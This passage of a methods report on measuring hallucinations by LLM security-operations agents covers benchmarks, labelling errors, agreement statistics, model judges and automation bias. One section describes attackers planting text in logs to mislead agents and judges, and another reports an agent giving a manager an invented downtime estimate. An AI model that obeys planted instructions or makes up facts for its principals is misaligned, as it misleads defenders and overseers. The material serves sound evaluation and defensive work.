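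The remaining actions would be those whose stated reason appears nowhere in the agent's input. OpenSec doesn't count these separately. An evaluator could estimate their number by checking the reason for each wrong containment against the evidence the agent had read by that step. Correct actions would need the same check, because an agent can isolate the right machine for an invented reason.

All these rates depend on how the scenarios are written. During development, Barnes found that models were less likely to contain anything when the evidence lacked realistic details about its source. He also has no results from human responders, so it isn't clear how many wrong containments a competent person would make in 15 steps.

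### Newer models on SecRespond

GPT-4.1 and the four models in OpenSec are old by late-2026 standards. SecRespond, from July 2026, tested 23 more recent LLMs on its ten disk copies. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 72.4% of the checkpoints, averaged over finding problems and planning fixes. No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten computers.

The models did best when a security alert had already pointed to the problem. On average they passed 75.4% of the checkpoints for identifying parts of the intrusion, such as malicious files, but 58.8% of those for finding how the attacker had arranged to keep access. Every model was better at finding problems than at planning fixes, and for GPT-5.5 the gap was 34.7 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found that agents tended to apply the obvious first fix and leave out the rest.

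These are mostly errors of omission, which suggests incomplete searching more than hallucination. But the checkpoints cover problems that the experts already knew about. An agent might lose no points for inventing an extra backdoor, so a high score on SecRespond doesn't establish a low hallucination rate. Three LLMs graded the reports, which also introduces a source of error that comparison with a fixed label avoids.

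### Errors in the recordings

A staged attack supplies reliable answers only if the record of the attack is accurate. The best-studied case of an inaccurate record is CIC-IDS-2017, which contains five days of simulated traffic from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. It is still one of the most widely used datasets for testing intrusion detection, according to *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026).

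In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen traced how the dataset's labels were assigned. The dataset divides traffic into flows, each meant to represent one network connection. Its makers labelled a flow as an attack if it ran between the attacker's and the victim's addresses during a certain period, without checking whether anything harmful happened in it. Many of the flows labelled as attacks carried no data from the attacker.

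The software that built the flows also misunderstood how connections end. It often split off the last few packets of a connection as a separate flow, and these fragments made up about a quarter of the dataset. After fixing the software and moving the empty connections into a separate "attempted" category, Engelen and colleagues had far fewer attacks left in some classes. They then trained the same kind of classifier on the old and the new versions:

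| Attack | Flows before | Flows after | Classifier's F1 before | Classifier's F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Injecting scripts into web pages | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Botnet traffic | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The script-injection scores come from very few test cases. Harmless traffic and a few large attacks dominate the dataset, so overall accuracy was 0.99 both before and after the corrections, which made the errors easy to overlook. On the original data, the classifier had learned to recognise failed connections instead of botnet traffic, a shortcut much like the two rule numbers in ALERT-BENCH.

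Other researchers have found more mistakes. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* describes attacks that lack a correct label and packets that are duplicated or out of order. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) found further errors in this dataset and its 2018 successor, and recommend that dataset publishers also release their labeling code. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) notes that several corrected versions now exist. Readers therefore can't tell which labels a study used if it names only "CIC-IDS-2017".

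Labelling errors like these can make an accurate agent look worse than it is. Suppose that 200 alerts are labelled as attacks but 20 of them are harmless. An agent that judged every alert correctly would close those 20 and receive a false-negative rate of 10%, and it could lower that rate only by repeating the labellers' mistakes.

Some disagreements are about what counts as an attack. A failed connection from an infected computer did no harm, but an analyst might still want to know about it. Engelen and colleagues' "attempted" category separates what the attacker intended from what the attack achieved. Benchmark designers who combine the two should at least state whether they count failed attempts as attacks.

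### Response plans written by the researchers

No recording contains the correct response plan. Hammar and colleagues tested their 2026 system on 25 incidents from four datasets, including CIC-IDS-2017 and the Austrian recordings. The datasets mark log entries as harmless or malicious, but the researchers had to write the response plans themselves, using each dataset's notes on the time of the attack, the addresses involved and the method.

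Mistakes in the notes matter more here than the flow errors in CIC-IDS-2017, because Hammar and colleagues generated new alerts from the original packets. Engelen and colleagues found that the published attack times were imprecise and that a fault in one denial-of-service tool made its attack ineffective. A plan written from those notes could include a response to an attack that did not work.

Even with perfect notes, an incident can have several good responses. One of the published examples is a server infected with ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files for ransom. The plan has six steps:

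1. Disconnect the server and block the address it was contacting.
2. Check the network for other infected machines.
3. Copy the server's disk as evidence.
4. Wipe the disk.
5. Upgrade the outdated operating systems.
6. Restore the data from a backup and reconnect the server.

Another responder might keep the infected server in storage as evidence and rebuild the service on a new machine. That plan preserves the evidence and removes the attacker without a disk copy or a wipe. A grader who expected steps 3 and 4 could wrongly conclude that the evidence was lost and the attacker was still there.

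Rejecting a valid alternative action would also lengthen the measured recovery time, because that stage stays open and the LLM has to propose another action. The complete system needed 12.02 actions on average, compared with 16.21 for the next best model. Some of that difference could come from valid actions that didn't match the researchers' idea of a good response. Hammar and colleagues reduce this risk by telling the LLM the ideal order of the stages in the prompt, and they define recovery by what the actions achieve, such as revoking the attacker's access. But they don't give a rule for how far an action can depart from their plan before it counts as ineffective.

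The same team also fine-tuned its own system's LLM on examples of incident response. If those examples resemble the reference plans in style, the system has an advantage over general-purpose models that would respond just as well in a different way. The team has published all the plans, so other researchers could test this by asking experienced responders to write their own plans for the 25 incidents and scoring them by the same method. If those plans also contained many "ineffective" actions, the reference plans would be at fault.

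Evaluators could avoid some of these problems by carrying out each plan in a virtual copy of the network and checking whether the attacker still has access. This doesn't require a reference plan, but a person would still have to judge whether a step was unnecessary.

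## Labels from people and from model judges

A program can't determine whether a response step was necessary or whether the evidence justified a conclusion, so a person or a model judge has to read the log. A model judge is an LLM that labels another model's claims or actions. Both people and model judges make mistakes, which can change a measured hallucination rate by more than the differences between agents.

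### Ten annotators and 693 runs

For AgentHallu, Liu and colleagues collected 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, with an average of 7.6 steps, and ten graduate-level annotators with expertise in AI labelled them. The annotators decided whether each run was hallucinated. If it was, they also chose a category of error and the step responsible. Before any discussion, they agreed this often:

| Question | All runs | Highest, by subject | Lowest, by subject |
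|---|---|---|---|
| Was the run hallucinated? | 98.9% | 100% (mathematics and general tasks) | 98.0% (science) |
| Which category of error? | 81.9% | 92.2% (tool use) | 74.3% (science) |
| Which step was responsible? | 77.9% | 85.4% (tool use) | 69.2% (general tasks) |

The first figure is high because the annotators had the correct answers and only had to compare each run's final answer with them. Someone reviewing a real security log has no such answers, so their task is more like finding the responsible step, on which the annotators disagreed more than a fifth of the time.

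Even the 77.9% agreement between annotators may be too high, because they worked from LLM suggestions. Two LLMs drafted a worked solution to each question from the correct answer, and LLMs then suggested where the run had gone wrong. The annotators checked these suggestions and traced errors back to their source. Two people who see the same suggestion are more likely to agree, even when it is wrong. The annotators settled their remaining disagreements by discussion, which produces a single label but doesn't show how often that label is right.

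Liu and colleagues dropped the runs on which four LLMs agreed. Those runs were probably mostly easy, so agreement on ordinary runs might be higher. Dropping them also lowers the scores of model judges. Suppose a judge is right about 850 of 1,000 runs, and the four LLMs agree on 500 of the 1,000. The judge is right about 480 of those 500 and makes the same mistake as all four LLMs on the other 20. It is right about 370 of the 500 runs that remain, so its score falls from 85% to 74%. The filter also removes the 20 shared mistakes from the test, which are the ones a panel of judges would miss.

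### Agreement when hallucinations are rare

Most runs in AgentHallu are hallucinated. In the log of a working agent most actions probably aren't, and then the percentage of agreement means very little, because two labellers who flagged nothing at all would agree 100% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items that both people labeled the same way. The expected agreement, p_e, is the share they would agree on if each flagged the same number of items but picked them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows two invented samples of 1,000 actions.

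| | Hallucinations rare | Hallucinations common |
|---|---|---|
| Both labellers flag the action | 5 | 485 |
| Only the first flags it | 15 | 15 |
| Only the second flags it | 15 | 15 |
| Neither flags it | 965 | 485 |
| Raw agreement | 97% | 97% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 96.1% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.23 | 0.94 |

In the left-hand sample, both labellers report a hallucination rate of 2%, but they agree on only 5 of the 35 actions that either flagged. A team could publish "2%, with 97% agreement" without knowing which actions were hallucinated.

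In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), two reviewers independently sorted 693 alerts from SonarQube, a program that scans code for weaknesses, into true and false alarms. They agreed on 98.3% of the alerts, but kappa was 0. This was probably because one reviewer gave every alert the same label, which makes the observed and expected agreement identical. Only 4 of SonarQube's 698 alerts turned out to be false alarms, so the reviewers had little reason to disagree.

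*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that one category usually dominates in security data, and that a low kappa with high raw agreement doesn't necessarily mean the labelling was poor. But a hallucination rate measures the rare category, so if kappa is low, readers need the four counts from the table to see whether the labellers flagged the same actions.

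Agreement scores need an uncertainty interval. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* compares an expert ranking of 17 risks with incident records and gets a weighted kappa of 0.20. The 90% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be moderate or no better than chance.

A high kappa can also be misleading if it pools easy questions with hard ones. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that investigates alerts in a university's SOC. Two researchers answered 30 yes-or-no questions about each of 78 tickets and agreed on 2,322 of the 2,340 answers, for a kappa of 0.965. Only one question was about hallucination or fabrication, and the answer was yes for one ticket in the full set of 108. Nearly all the agreement came from other questions, such as whether the analyst had reused the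 agent's text. The kappa is therefore almost no evidence that two people would recognise the same hallucinations.

### How far analysts agree about alerts

Security analysts, the obvious people to label an agent's verdicts, often disagree with each other. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts their usual tools and 30 minutes to decide whether each of six alerts from their own SOC was a true or a false alarm, and to explain why.

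| Alert | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for weaknesses | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Developers' network traffic | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's control server | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Windows connection check | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi traffic | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Malicious script | 10 | 1 | 1 |

They were right in 60 of 72 cases (83%). These counts imply that two randomly chosen analysts who both answered would agree about 78% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that allows for many labellers and missing answers, is just over 0.5. The researchers chose alerts of varied difficulty and set a tight time limit, so agreement on routine work may be higher.

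Even the answers used for scoring are uncertain. The paper lists the Windows connection check as a false alarm, but describes it in a footnote as a true alarm because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts' score drops to 54 out of 72, or 75%.

The analysts' explanations were much worse than their verdicts. They made the correct decision and properly explained it in 31% of cases. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed the developers' traffic, but only one gave a valid reason. The three reviewers who graded the explanations initially agreed on 82% of their grades, so the grades also contain errors. An evaluator who checks an agent's stated reasons should probably check some analysts' reasons by the same standard, because without that comparison the agent may look unusually bad.

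A single analyst's verdict is a weak reference for judging an agent. If analysts split nine to three on an alert and the majority is right, a randomly chosen analyst's label would mark a correct agent wrong a quarter of the time. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that second-tier analysts typically catch 85–90% of real attacks and correctly reject 70–80% of false alarms, according to operational data. An agent that judged every false alarm correctly would therefore disagree with those analysts on 20–30% of them.

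An agent can also disagree with an analyst without hallucinating. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts kept the agent's verdict on 72 of 108 tickets. On 7 of the other 36, the agent called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. The researchers found a clear error by the agent in only one of those seven. The alert linked to a known malware sample as background information, but the agent wrote as though the sample had been on the computer. They considered the other six judgement calls, five of which depended on how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation.

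The agent's error rate is 33% if every changed verdict counts as an error, 6.5% if only outright conflicts count, and 0.9% if only the clear error among those conflicts counts. None of these is a reliable hallucination rate, because the analysts read the agent's reasoning before deciding and may have accepted some of its mistakes.

### Leaving out disputed items

Some evaluators don't score samples whose labels are in doubt. AWS's *The state of AI for security* presents a benchmark of 14,822 code samples that tests whether LLMs can distinguish real weaknesses from code that only looks dangerous. Several reviewers re-examine every label without seeing each other's decisions. AWS moves any sample with a disputed label to an unscored pool and never corrects the label. The benchmark scores 9,695 samples and mixes in the other 5,127 unscored, partly to make it harder to game.

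This rule prevents a mistaken challenge from putting a wrong label into the scored set, but it can't remove an error that all the reviewers share, because nobody disputes it. People checked 100 randomly chosen scored samples and found no errors, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, or nearly 290 of the scored samples.

Leaving out disputed items also means that the rate covers only the items reviewers agreed on. Suppose reviewers dispute 100 of an agent's 1,000 actions, and 45 of the other 900 are hallucinated. The published rate would be 5%. The rate for all 1,000 would be 4.5% if none of the disputed actions were hallucinated, and 14.5% if all of them were. The true rate is likely above 5%, since actions that are hard to judge were probably also hard for the agent. An evaluator can publish the number of disputed actions with the 5% so readers can calculate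 this range.

AWS's rule for disputes is almost the reverse of the AgentHallu filter, which removed runs that LLMs agreed about. For their legal benchmark, Zhou and colleagues kept a closed question only if six models all failed it on all four attempts. These rules make sense for building a hard or clean test, but none of the resulting rates can be applied to an agent's ordinary work.

### A judge for frozen decisions

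Agents rarely take the same path twice, which makes it hard to compare two models at the same decision. For MIRAGE-Bench, Zhang and colleagues ran agents in six existing test environments on tasks likely to cause trouble, such as those with missing details in the instructions or goals that the software made impossible. They saved the model's full input at the step where the trouble arose. Each model under test then chooses the next action from the same saved input. The LLM o4-mini wrote variations of these inputs.

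In the run that inspired one group of tests, an agent had to ask a manager for approval to take some code repositories offline. The manager asked how long they would be unavailable. The agent told her one to two weeks, though nothing in its context said how long it would take. A faithful agent would have said it didn't know or asked the person who set the task.

There are too many acceptable replies to list in advance, so o4-mini also acts as the judge. It has a separate prompt for each type of problem, and each prompt explains the problem and defines scores of 0 (hallucinated), 1 (incomplete) and 2 (faithful). For a pop-up advertisement, for example, an agent gets 2 for ignoring or closing it, 1 for stopping to report it, and 0 for treating it as part of the task and clicking it. The judge sees the agent's stated reasoning as well as its action, and must give a reason for the score.

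Zhang and colleagues compared three model judges with human labels on 160 decisions, spread roughly evenly over the three scores.

| Judge | Same score as people, all decisions | Same score as people, hallucinated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 75.6% | 78.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.9% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.9% | 80.6% |

The last column is the judge's sensitivity, the share of hallucinated items that it flags. A hallucination rate also depends on specificity, the share of other items that the judge correctly leaves unflagged. We can only calculate a range for specificity from the table. If a third of the decisions were hallucinated, o4-mini gave the wrong score to about 26% of the rest. Some of those mistakes only confused "incomplete" with "faithful", which doesn't affect the hallucination rate, so o4-mini's specificity was between 74% and 100%.

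The judge's scores also varied without any change in the agent. When Zhang and colleagues reran o4-mini with some randomness in its output, 85% of its scores matched the originals in one run and 82% in another. Rearranging the prompt's sections changed 12.5% of the scores in one version and 22.5% in the other.

Changing what the prompt requires can have a much larger effect. In the AWS benchmark, GPT-5.4 called 81.0% of safe code vulnerable and missed 1.5% of real weaknesses. When the prompt required proof that an attack would work, false alarms fell to 10.1%, but the model missed 33.6% of the weaknesses. A hallucination judge told to flag only proven errors might change in the same way. Two rates from the same judge model are therefore comparable only if the prompt was the same, and a new prompt needs a new comparison with human labels.

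### Finding the step that went wrong

In AgentHallu, Liu and colleagues tested 13 LLMs as judges without giving them the correct answer, which a judge wouldn't have on a real log either. GPT-5 was best at deciding whether a run was hallucinated, with an F1 of 70.2 (averaged over hallucinated and other runs), compared with 48.5 for random guessing. It classified 70.6% of the runs correctly, but a judge that called every run hallucinated would have been correct on about 64%.

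The published scores imply that GPT-5 had a sensitivity of about 64% and a specificity of about 83%. If only 10% of runs were hallucinated, a judge with those error rates would flag about 22% of all runs, and most of those would not be hallucinated. GPT-5's error rates may be lower on ordinary runs, because the benchmark left out many easy ones.

Finding the responsible step was much harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the main test, identifying 41.1% of steps correctly, compared with 8.7% for random choice. For errors in using tools, the five proprietary models averaged 11.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 14.6% of these right, and GPT-5 got 4.9%, which is below the 7.2% expected from random choice. Liu and colleagues suggest that such errors are difficult because the judge has to keep track of what each tool call changed. This is a problem for judging security agents, which spend most of their time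 calling tools.

Showing GPT-5 the run one step at a time raised its score for finding the step from 32.7% to 42.7%, slightly above Gemini's best, but used more than three times as much text. Longer runs were harder to judge. In the main test, GPT-5 found the step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and 23.9% of those with eleven or more.

Those judges date from 2025. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues divided the judge's work into smaller questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 uses the verified answer to each legal question to write a checklist of possible errors, which legal experts correct. The judge then reads the whole run and decides whether each listed error is present, using a separate prompt for each of seven categories of error. Its decisions matched the experts' 86.9% of the time, while the three experts agreed with each other 95.1% of the time.

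The higher agreement here, 86.9% against 76% for MIRAGE-Bench, may partly reflect that a yes-or-no decision is easier to match than one of three scores. If about a quarter of the errors on the checklists were present, a judge that flagged nothing would agree with the experts about 75% of the time, and 86.9% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.65. The judge also starts from a verified answer, which a reviewer of real security work seldom has.

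Newer models still make many errors when they judge security material without tools. AWS tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and none kept both its false alarm rate and its miss rate below 10%. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate, at 79.3%, but it flagged 24.9% of the safe code and missed 16.8% of the real weaknesses. Judges that can run searches or test code might do better, but AWS didn't test them.

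### When the judge shares the agent's blind spots

A judge is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. If the same LLM does both jobs, it may misread a log entry when acting as the agent, misread it the same way when judging, and approve its own error.

The replayed alerts in ALERT-BENCH show how strongly errors can overlap. If the five GPT-4.1 methods that Tsegai and colleagues compared had made independent mistakes, all five would have missed about 9 of the 225 attack alerts, but they all missed 26. Two of the 26 have log lines almost identical to ones with the opposite label, so no method could have distinguished them by the log line alone. A sixth GPT-4.1 method might well have made the same mistake on the other 24.

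Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three independent judges that each catch 80% of hallucinations would catch about 90% by majority vote, but if all three miss the same 20%, the vote still catches only 80%. AWS similarly notes that asking one model repeatedly only samples the same judgement again.

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 for a related bias, favouring its own writing. GPT-5 graded explanations written by five models, including itself, and its grades for its own explanations differed from people's by only 0.15 points on a five-point scale. This suggests that it doesn't have that bias. GPT-5 had an explanation written by a person to compare each answer with, so the result isn't evidence about blind spots.

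Using a judge from a different developer is a sensible precaution, though models from different developers may still miss some of the same hallucinations. It is better to have people label a sample of the agent's own hallucinations and count how many the judge catches, because a sensitivity measured on other agents could be too high for this one.

### Log text written by an attacker

A model judge that grades security agents has to read text that attackers can influence, such as emails, file names and web requests. Planted instructions misled some of the agents in OpenSec, and they could mislead the judge too, because it is also an LLM reading the same material. Attackers could plant text that leads an agent to leave a machine alone and then leads the judge to rate that decision as well supported. They could also plant instructions telling the judge to give a good score.

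Zhang and colleagues chose difficulties that arise without an attacker, so the accuracy of their judges under attack is unknown. An average over logs that mix ordinary and attacked episodes could also hide a judge's failures under attack. Suppose a judge catches 80% of hallucinations in ordinary episodes and none in episodes with planted text. If 5% of all hallucinations occur in episodes with planted text, the judge's overall sensitivity is still 76%.

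One remedy is to include planted text in the validation sample and report the judge's errors on those episodes separately. An evaluator could also run the judge with and without the suspicious text and send any labels that change to a person. Some labels will change for a good reason, because the attacker's text is often the main evidence of the attack. When a claim can be checked against a log field, a program is safer than a judge because it doesn't follow instructions in the text.

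### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Epidemiologists have to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and the same correction works for a judge. The judge flags some items correctly and others wrongly, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

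Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags 12% of an agent's actions. The corrected rate depends heavily on its specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 15% |
| 0.96 | 10.5% |
| 0.92 | 5.6% |
| 0.88 | 0% |

At a specificity of 0.88, the judge would flag 12% of the actions even if none were hallucinated. Below 0.88, the formula gives a negative rate, so the estimates of the judge's errors don't fit this log or chance has distorted the figures. Specificity matters so much because most actions aren't hallucinated, the same base-rate effect Axelsson described for intrusion alarms.

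The sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from items that people have labelled, and a very small sample isn't enough. If people label 100 actions as sound and the judge flags 8 of them, the estimated specificity is 0.92, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.96. With an observed rate of 12%, the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10%, even if the sensitivity is known exactly.

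A team can avoid estimating the judge's error rates by sampling its flagged and unflagged actions separately. Suppose the judge flags 1,200 of 10,000 actions, and people check 200 of the flagged actions and 200 of the others, chosen at random. They find that 74 of the flagged actions (37%) and 3 of the unflagged ones (1.5%) are hallucinated. The estimated rate for the whole log is

0.12 × 37% + 0.88 × 1.5% = 5.8%

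with a 95% interval of roughly 4.6% to 8.4%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged actions, where each of the three hallucinations that people found stands for about 44 in the full log. Checking only the flagged actions, which is tempting because that's where most of the errors seem to be, would give 4.4% and leave out everything the judge missed.

If people had instead checked 400 random actions without a judge and found 23 hallucinations, the interval would have been about 3.9% to 8.5%, so the judge narrows it only a little in this example. A judge with fewer errors would save much more work, but a cheap one is still useful for finding hallucinations to study.

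The people checking the sample shouldn't see the judge's labels, since they might accept them without checking. The correction can only make a rate match the human labels, so any mistakes in those labels remain. The sample should also come from the log that the rate describes, because a judge's error rates may be quite different on a balanced test set or on another agent's runs.

GPT-4o's published hallucination rate on MIRAGE-Bench is 34%. With o4-mini's sensitivity of 78.9%, the correction gives a rate of 43% if o4-mini's specificity is perfect and 15% if it is 74%. This assumes that o4-mini made errors on GPT-4o's decisions as often as it did on the 160 that people labelled. The published rates for the other models are similarly uncertain. Most of this uncertainty would disappear if people labelled a few hundred more decisions that weren't hallucinated and counted how many o4-mini flagged.

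## Records from real use, where most decisions are never checked

Correcting a judge's errors requires a sample labelled by people, which a working SOC rarely has. Tsegai and colleagues could score all 1,247 of their replayed alerts because the attack was staged. On a live network, nobody has a record of what really happened, and many alerts are never reviewed. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article on AI investigators, cites a survey of 1,450 security specialists who reported an average of nearly 3,000 alerts a day, with 63% left unhandled. These figures are the specialists' own estimates, and the survey's sponsor, Vectra AI, sells detection software.

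Microsoft reports that its agents automate 75% of phishing and malware investigations in live environments, but this figure doesn't measure how often the agents are right.

### How a closed alert gets its label

Alerts usually get their labels by default when they are closed. In the support thread *False positive EDR System Alert*, a customer of the telephone-software company 3CX asked why antivirus software was flagging 3CX's app. (EDR, or endpoint detection and response, is software that watches individual computers for attacks.) Support staff eventually marked the case as a false positive because the customer had sent no updates and nobody else had reported anything similar. They may well have been right, but a dataset built from such tickets would record a false alarm confirmed by a person, when staff had only inferred it from the lack of further reports.

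Sometimes nobody could tell whether a decision was right, even if they checked. Antipov describes a new service appearing on ten servers at once, which could be an attack or ordinary maintenance. An agent or a reviewer can tell the two apart by finding the request that authorised the change. In a company that installs software first and does the paperwork later, that request may not exist.

Other closures are wrong. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) reports that live scans found EDR software had already marked 51% of infected computers as "mitigated", meaning dealt with. Because this is a percentage of infected computers, it doesn't show what share of all "mitigated" labels are false. If the scans found 100 infected machines, 51 of them had the label. If the software had put that label on 510 machines in total, 10% of the labels were wrong,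 and if it had put it on 5,100, only 1% were.

### A late label: the 3CX compromise

In March 2023, attackers who had broken into 3CX hid malicious code in updates to its desktop app. Conventional detection software raised the first alerts about the app a week before anyone published an explanation. An LLM agent triaging those alerts would also have had to judge them without one. The last column shows how an evaluator would have scored a decision to close one of these alerts as harmless.

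| Date | What people knew | Score for closing the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Detections of the app spike, and a customer asks on 3CX's forum whether others see them too | Correct |
| Next few days | 3CX runs the app through VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, and gets the all-clear twice | Correct, apparently with better evidence |
| 29 March | Several security companies announce that the app is compromised | Missed attack |
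| 30 March | 3CX discloses the breach and the US government issues an alert | Missed attack |

The first row comes from SentinelOne (2023), whose software was quarantining the app's installers by default, and from Ars Technica, which found the forum thread (*3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*). 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, explained the VirusTotal checks to The Register, and Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) reproduces his remarks. Galea said it was "not unusual" for apps of this kind to set off such alerts. The government alert is CISA's *Supply Chain Attack Against 3CXDesktopApp* (2023).

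Even the date of the first warning depends on the source. 3CX's *Security Incident Update* dates the first third-party report to 29 March, a week after the customer's question. An evaluator who relied only on that update would conclude that nobody could have known earlier.

Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the company's software blocked the 3CX app days before the attack was disclosed, and that an angry customer wrote, "You demolished my call center." The company's researchers needed almost a day to work out what the software had detected, and some customers overrode the block. Palo Alto Networks is advertising its product here, and it doesn't mention how many harmless apps the same software blocked that week. Still, anyone who had used customers' complaints to score the log on 25 March would have counted this correct block as a false positive.

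The delay can be much longer than a week. The attackers got into 3CX through an employee who had downloaded X_Trader, a financial trading program they had also tampered with. *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*, by the journalist Kim Zetter in Zero Day, dates the first tampered versions of X_Trader to November 2021. The link to 3CX became public about 17 months later, in April 2023. At least four other organisations installed the program between September and November 2022. If any of them closed an alert about it, that decision would have counted as correct for at least five months.

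When errors are discovered late, an agent's recent work looks better than its older work. Suppose an agent wrongly closes ten attack alerts every month, and its owners discover half of these errors within three months and the rest within a year. In December, their records would show all ten errors from November of the previous year but perhaps only one or two from the month just ended, so the agent would seem to have improved. A fairer comparison would count only the errors found within a fixed time of each alert, say 90 days, and leave out months too recent to have had that long.

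A late label changes the score for a decision, but it doesn't necessarily change the label for a claim. If an agent had written on 24 March, "VirusTotal reports no detections for this file," the claim would have been supported, and it would still count as supported in April. The claim "The app is harmless" would have been false even in March, and the scan was weak evidence for it while another product was quarantining the same app. If the log keeps each search result with its date, a reviewer can judge both claims by the evidence the agent had. A reviewer who instead repeats the search months later would find that many antivirus programs now detect the file, and might wrongly accuse the agent of inventing the clean result.

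### Analysts who copy the agent

The easiest labels to collect in a live SOC are the analysts' decisions to accept or overrule the agent. These labels are unreliable if analysts tend to accept whatever they are shown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this tendency, automation bias, as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It cites evidence from aviation and medical diagnosis, and notes that the effect varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

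Antipov's article opens with the claim that analysts who saw an AI's "safe" verdict missed three times as many attacks as those who worked without the AI. The figures match an experiment in Bono (2025), *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, which is probably the original source. Bono works at Microsoft, and the trial tested Microsoft's own agent for sorting emails that employees report as suspicious.

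The trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, and each analyst classified 25 real emails. The two groups relevant here are the control group of 52 analysts, who saw no sign of an AI, and the "aware" group of 56, who saw the agent's verdict and could read its explanation. The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono created some. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email whose verdict he had changed to "not malicious", adding a plausible explanation taken from a similar harmless email.

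| The agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong "not malicious": analyst missed the attack | 46% | 17% |
| Correct "not malicious": analyst agreed | 86% | 65% |
| Wrong "malicious": analyst made the same mistake | 54% | 48% |
| Correct "malicious": analyst agreed | 88% | 82% |

"Three times" is rounded up from 2.7, the ratio of 46% to 17%. With one altered attack per analyst, the percentages correspond to about 26 misses out of 56 and 9 out of 52. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is then roughly 1.4 to 5, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The differences for "malicious" verdicts, in the last two rows, could be due to chance.

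Copying the agent's verdicts was reasonable, because Bono had told the aware group that "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time, which was true of their queues (19 out of 20). On those 20 emails, the aware group's decisions were right about 84% of the time and the control group's about 66%. Seeing the verdict made analysts more accurate overall but also made them miss more of the attacks that the agent missed. An evaluation that reports only average accuracy would show only the first effect. Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025) found that analysts using the commercial tool Dropzone AI were 22–29% more accurate in simulated investigations, but they could have improved that much while still copying many of the tool's mistakes.

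Now suppose a SOC used such analysts to measure the agent's error rate. Take 1,000 emails that the agent closed, of which 50 were really attacks, and apply the rates from the trial:

| Who reviews the 1,000 closures | Attacks they reopen | Harmless emails they reopen | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts who see the verdict | 27 | 133 | 16% |
| Analysts who don't | 42 | 332 | 37% |
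| A perfect reviewer | 50 | 0 | 5% |

Hiding the verdict from the analysts stops them from copying it but makes the measured rate much worse. Nearly all the closed emails are harmless, so the analysts' false alarms far outnumber the agent's real errors. The trial's payment rules may have encouraged these false alarms. Analysts were paid partly by a score that gave four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so calling an email malicious was the better choice whenever the chance that it was malicious exceeded 20%. The false-alarm rate might be lower in ordinary work. But reviewers still need to be independent of the agent and considerably more accurate than it is, which is why Bono had experts analyse the 93 emails in depth before the trial.

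In the product, analysts don't review these closures, because the agent resolves every email it judges harmless. Bono argues that this is the best arrangement, since analysts would mostly agree with the agent anyway. His own figures suggest that skipping the review misses more attacks than this implies. He reports that Microsoft's internal measurements put the agent's recall, the share of attacks it catches, at about 80%. If analysts see only what the agent flags and confirm 88% of the attacks it catches, together they catch about 70% of all attacks. If they also reviewed the closures, they would catch 54% of the attacks the agent missed, for a total of about 81%. The SOC has to decide whether those 11 points are worth the analysts' time. The arrangement also makes the agent's errors harder to measure, because it removes the last routine check on its closures.

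Security staff seem aware of the danger. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), practitioners ranked overreliance on LLMs above hallucinations as a concern. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a hallucination does the most damage when the person reading it doesn't check it.

### Weighting the decisions that somebody checked

Even if reviewers made no mistakes, the decisions they check would not be a representative sample of all decisions. Analysts review escalated alerts as part of their job, but they review closed ones only when asked.

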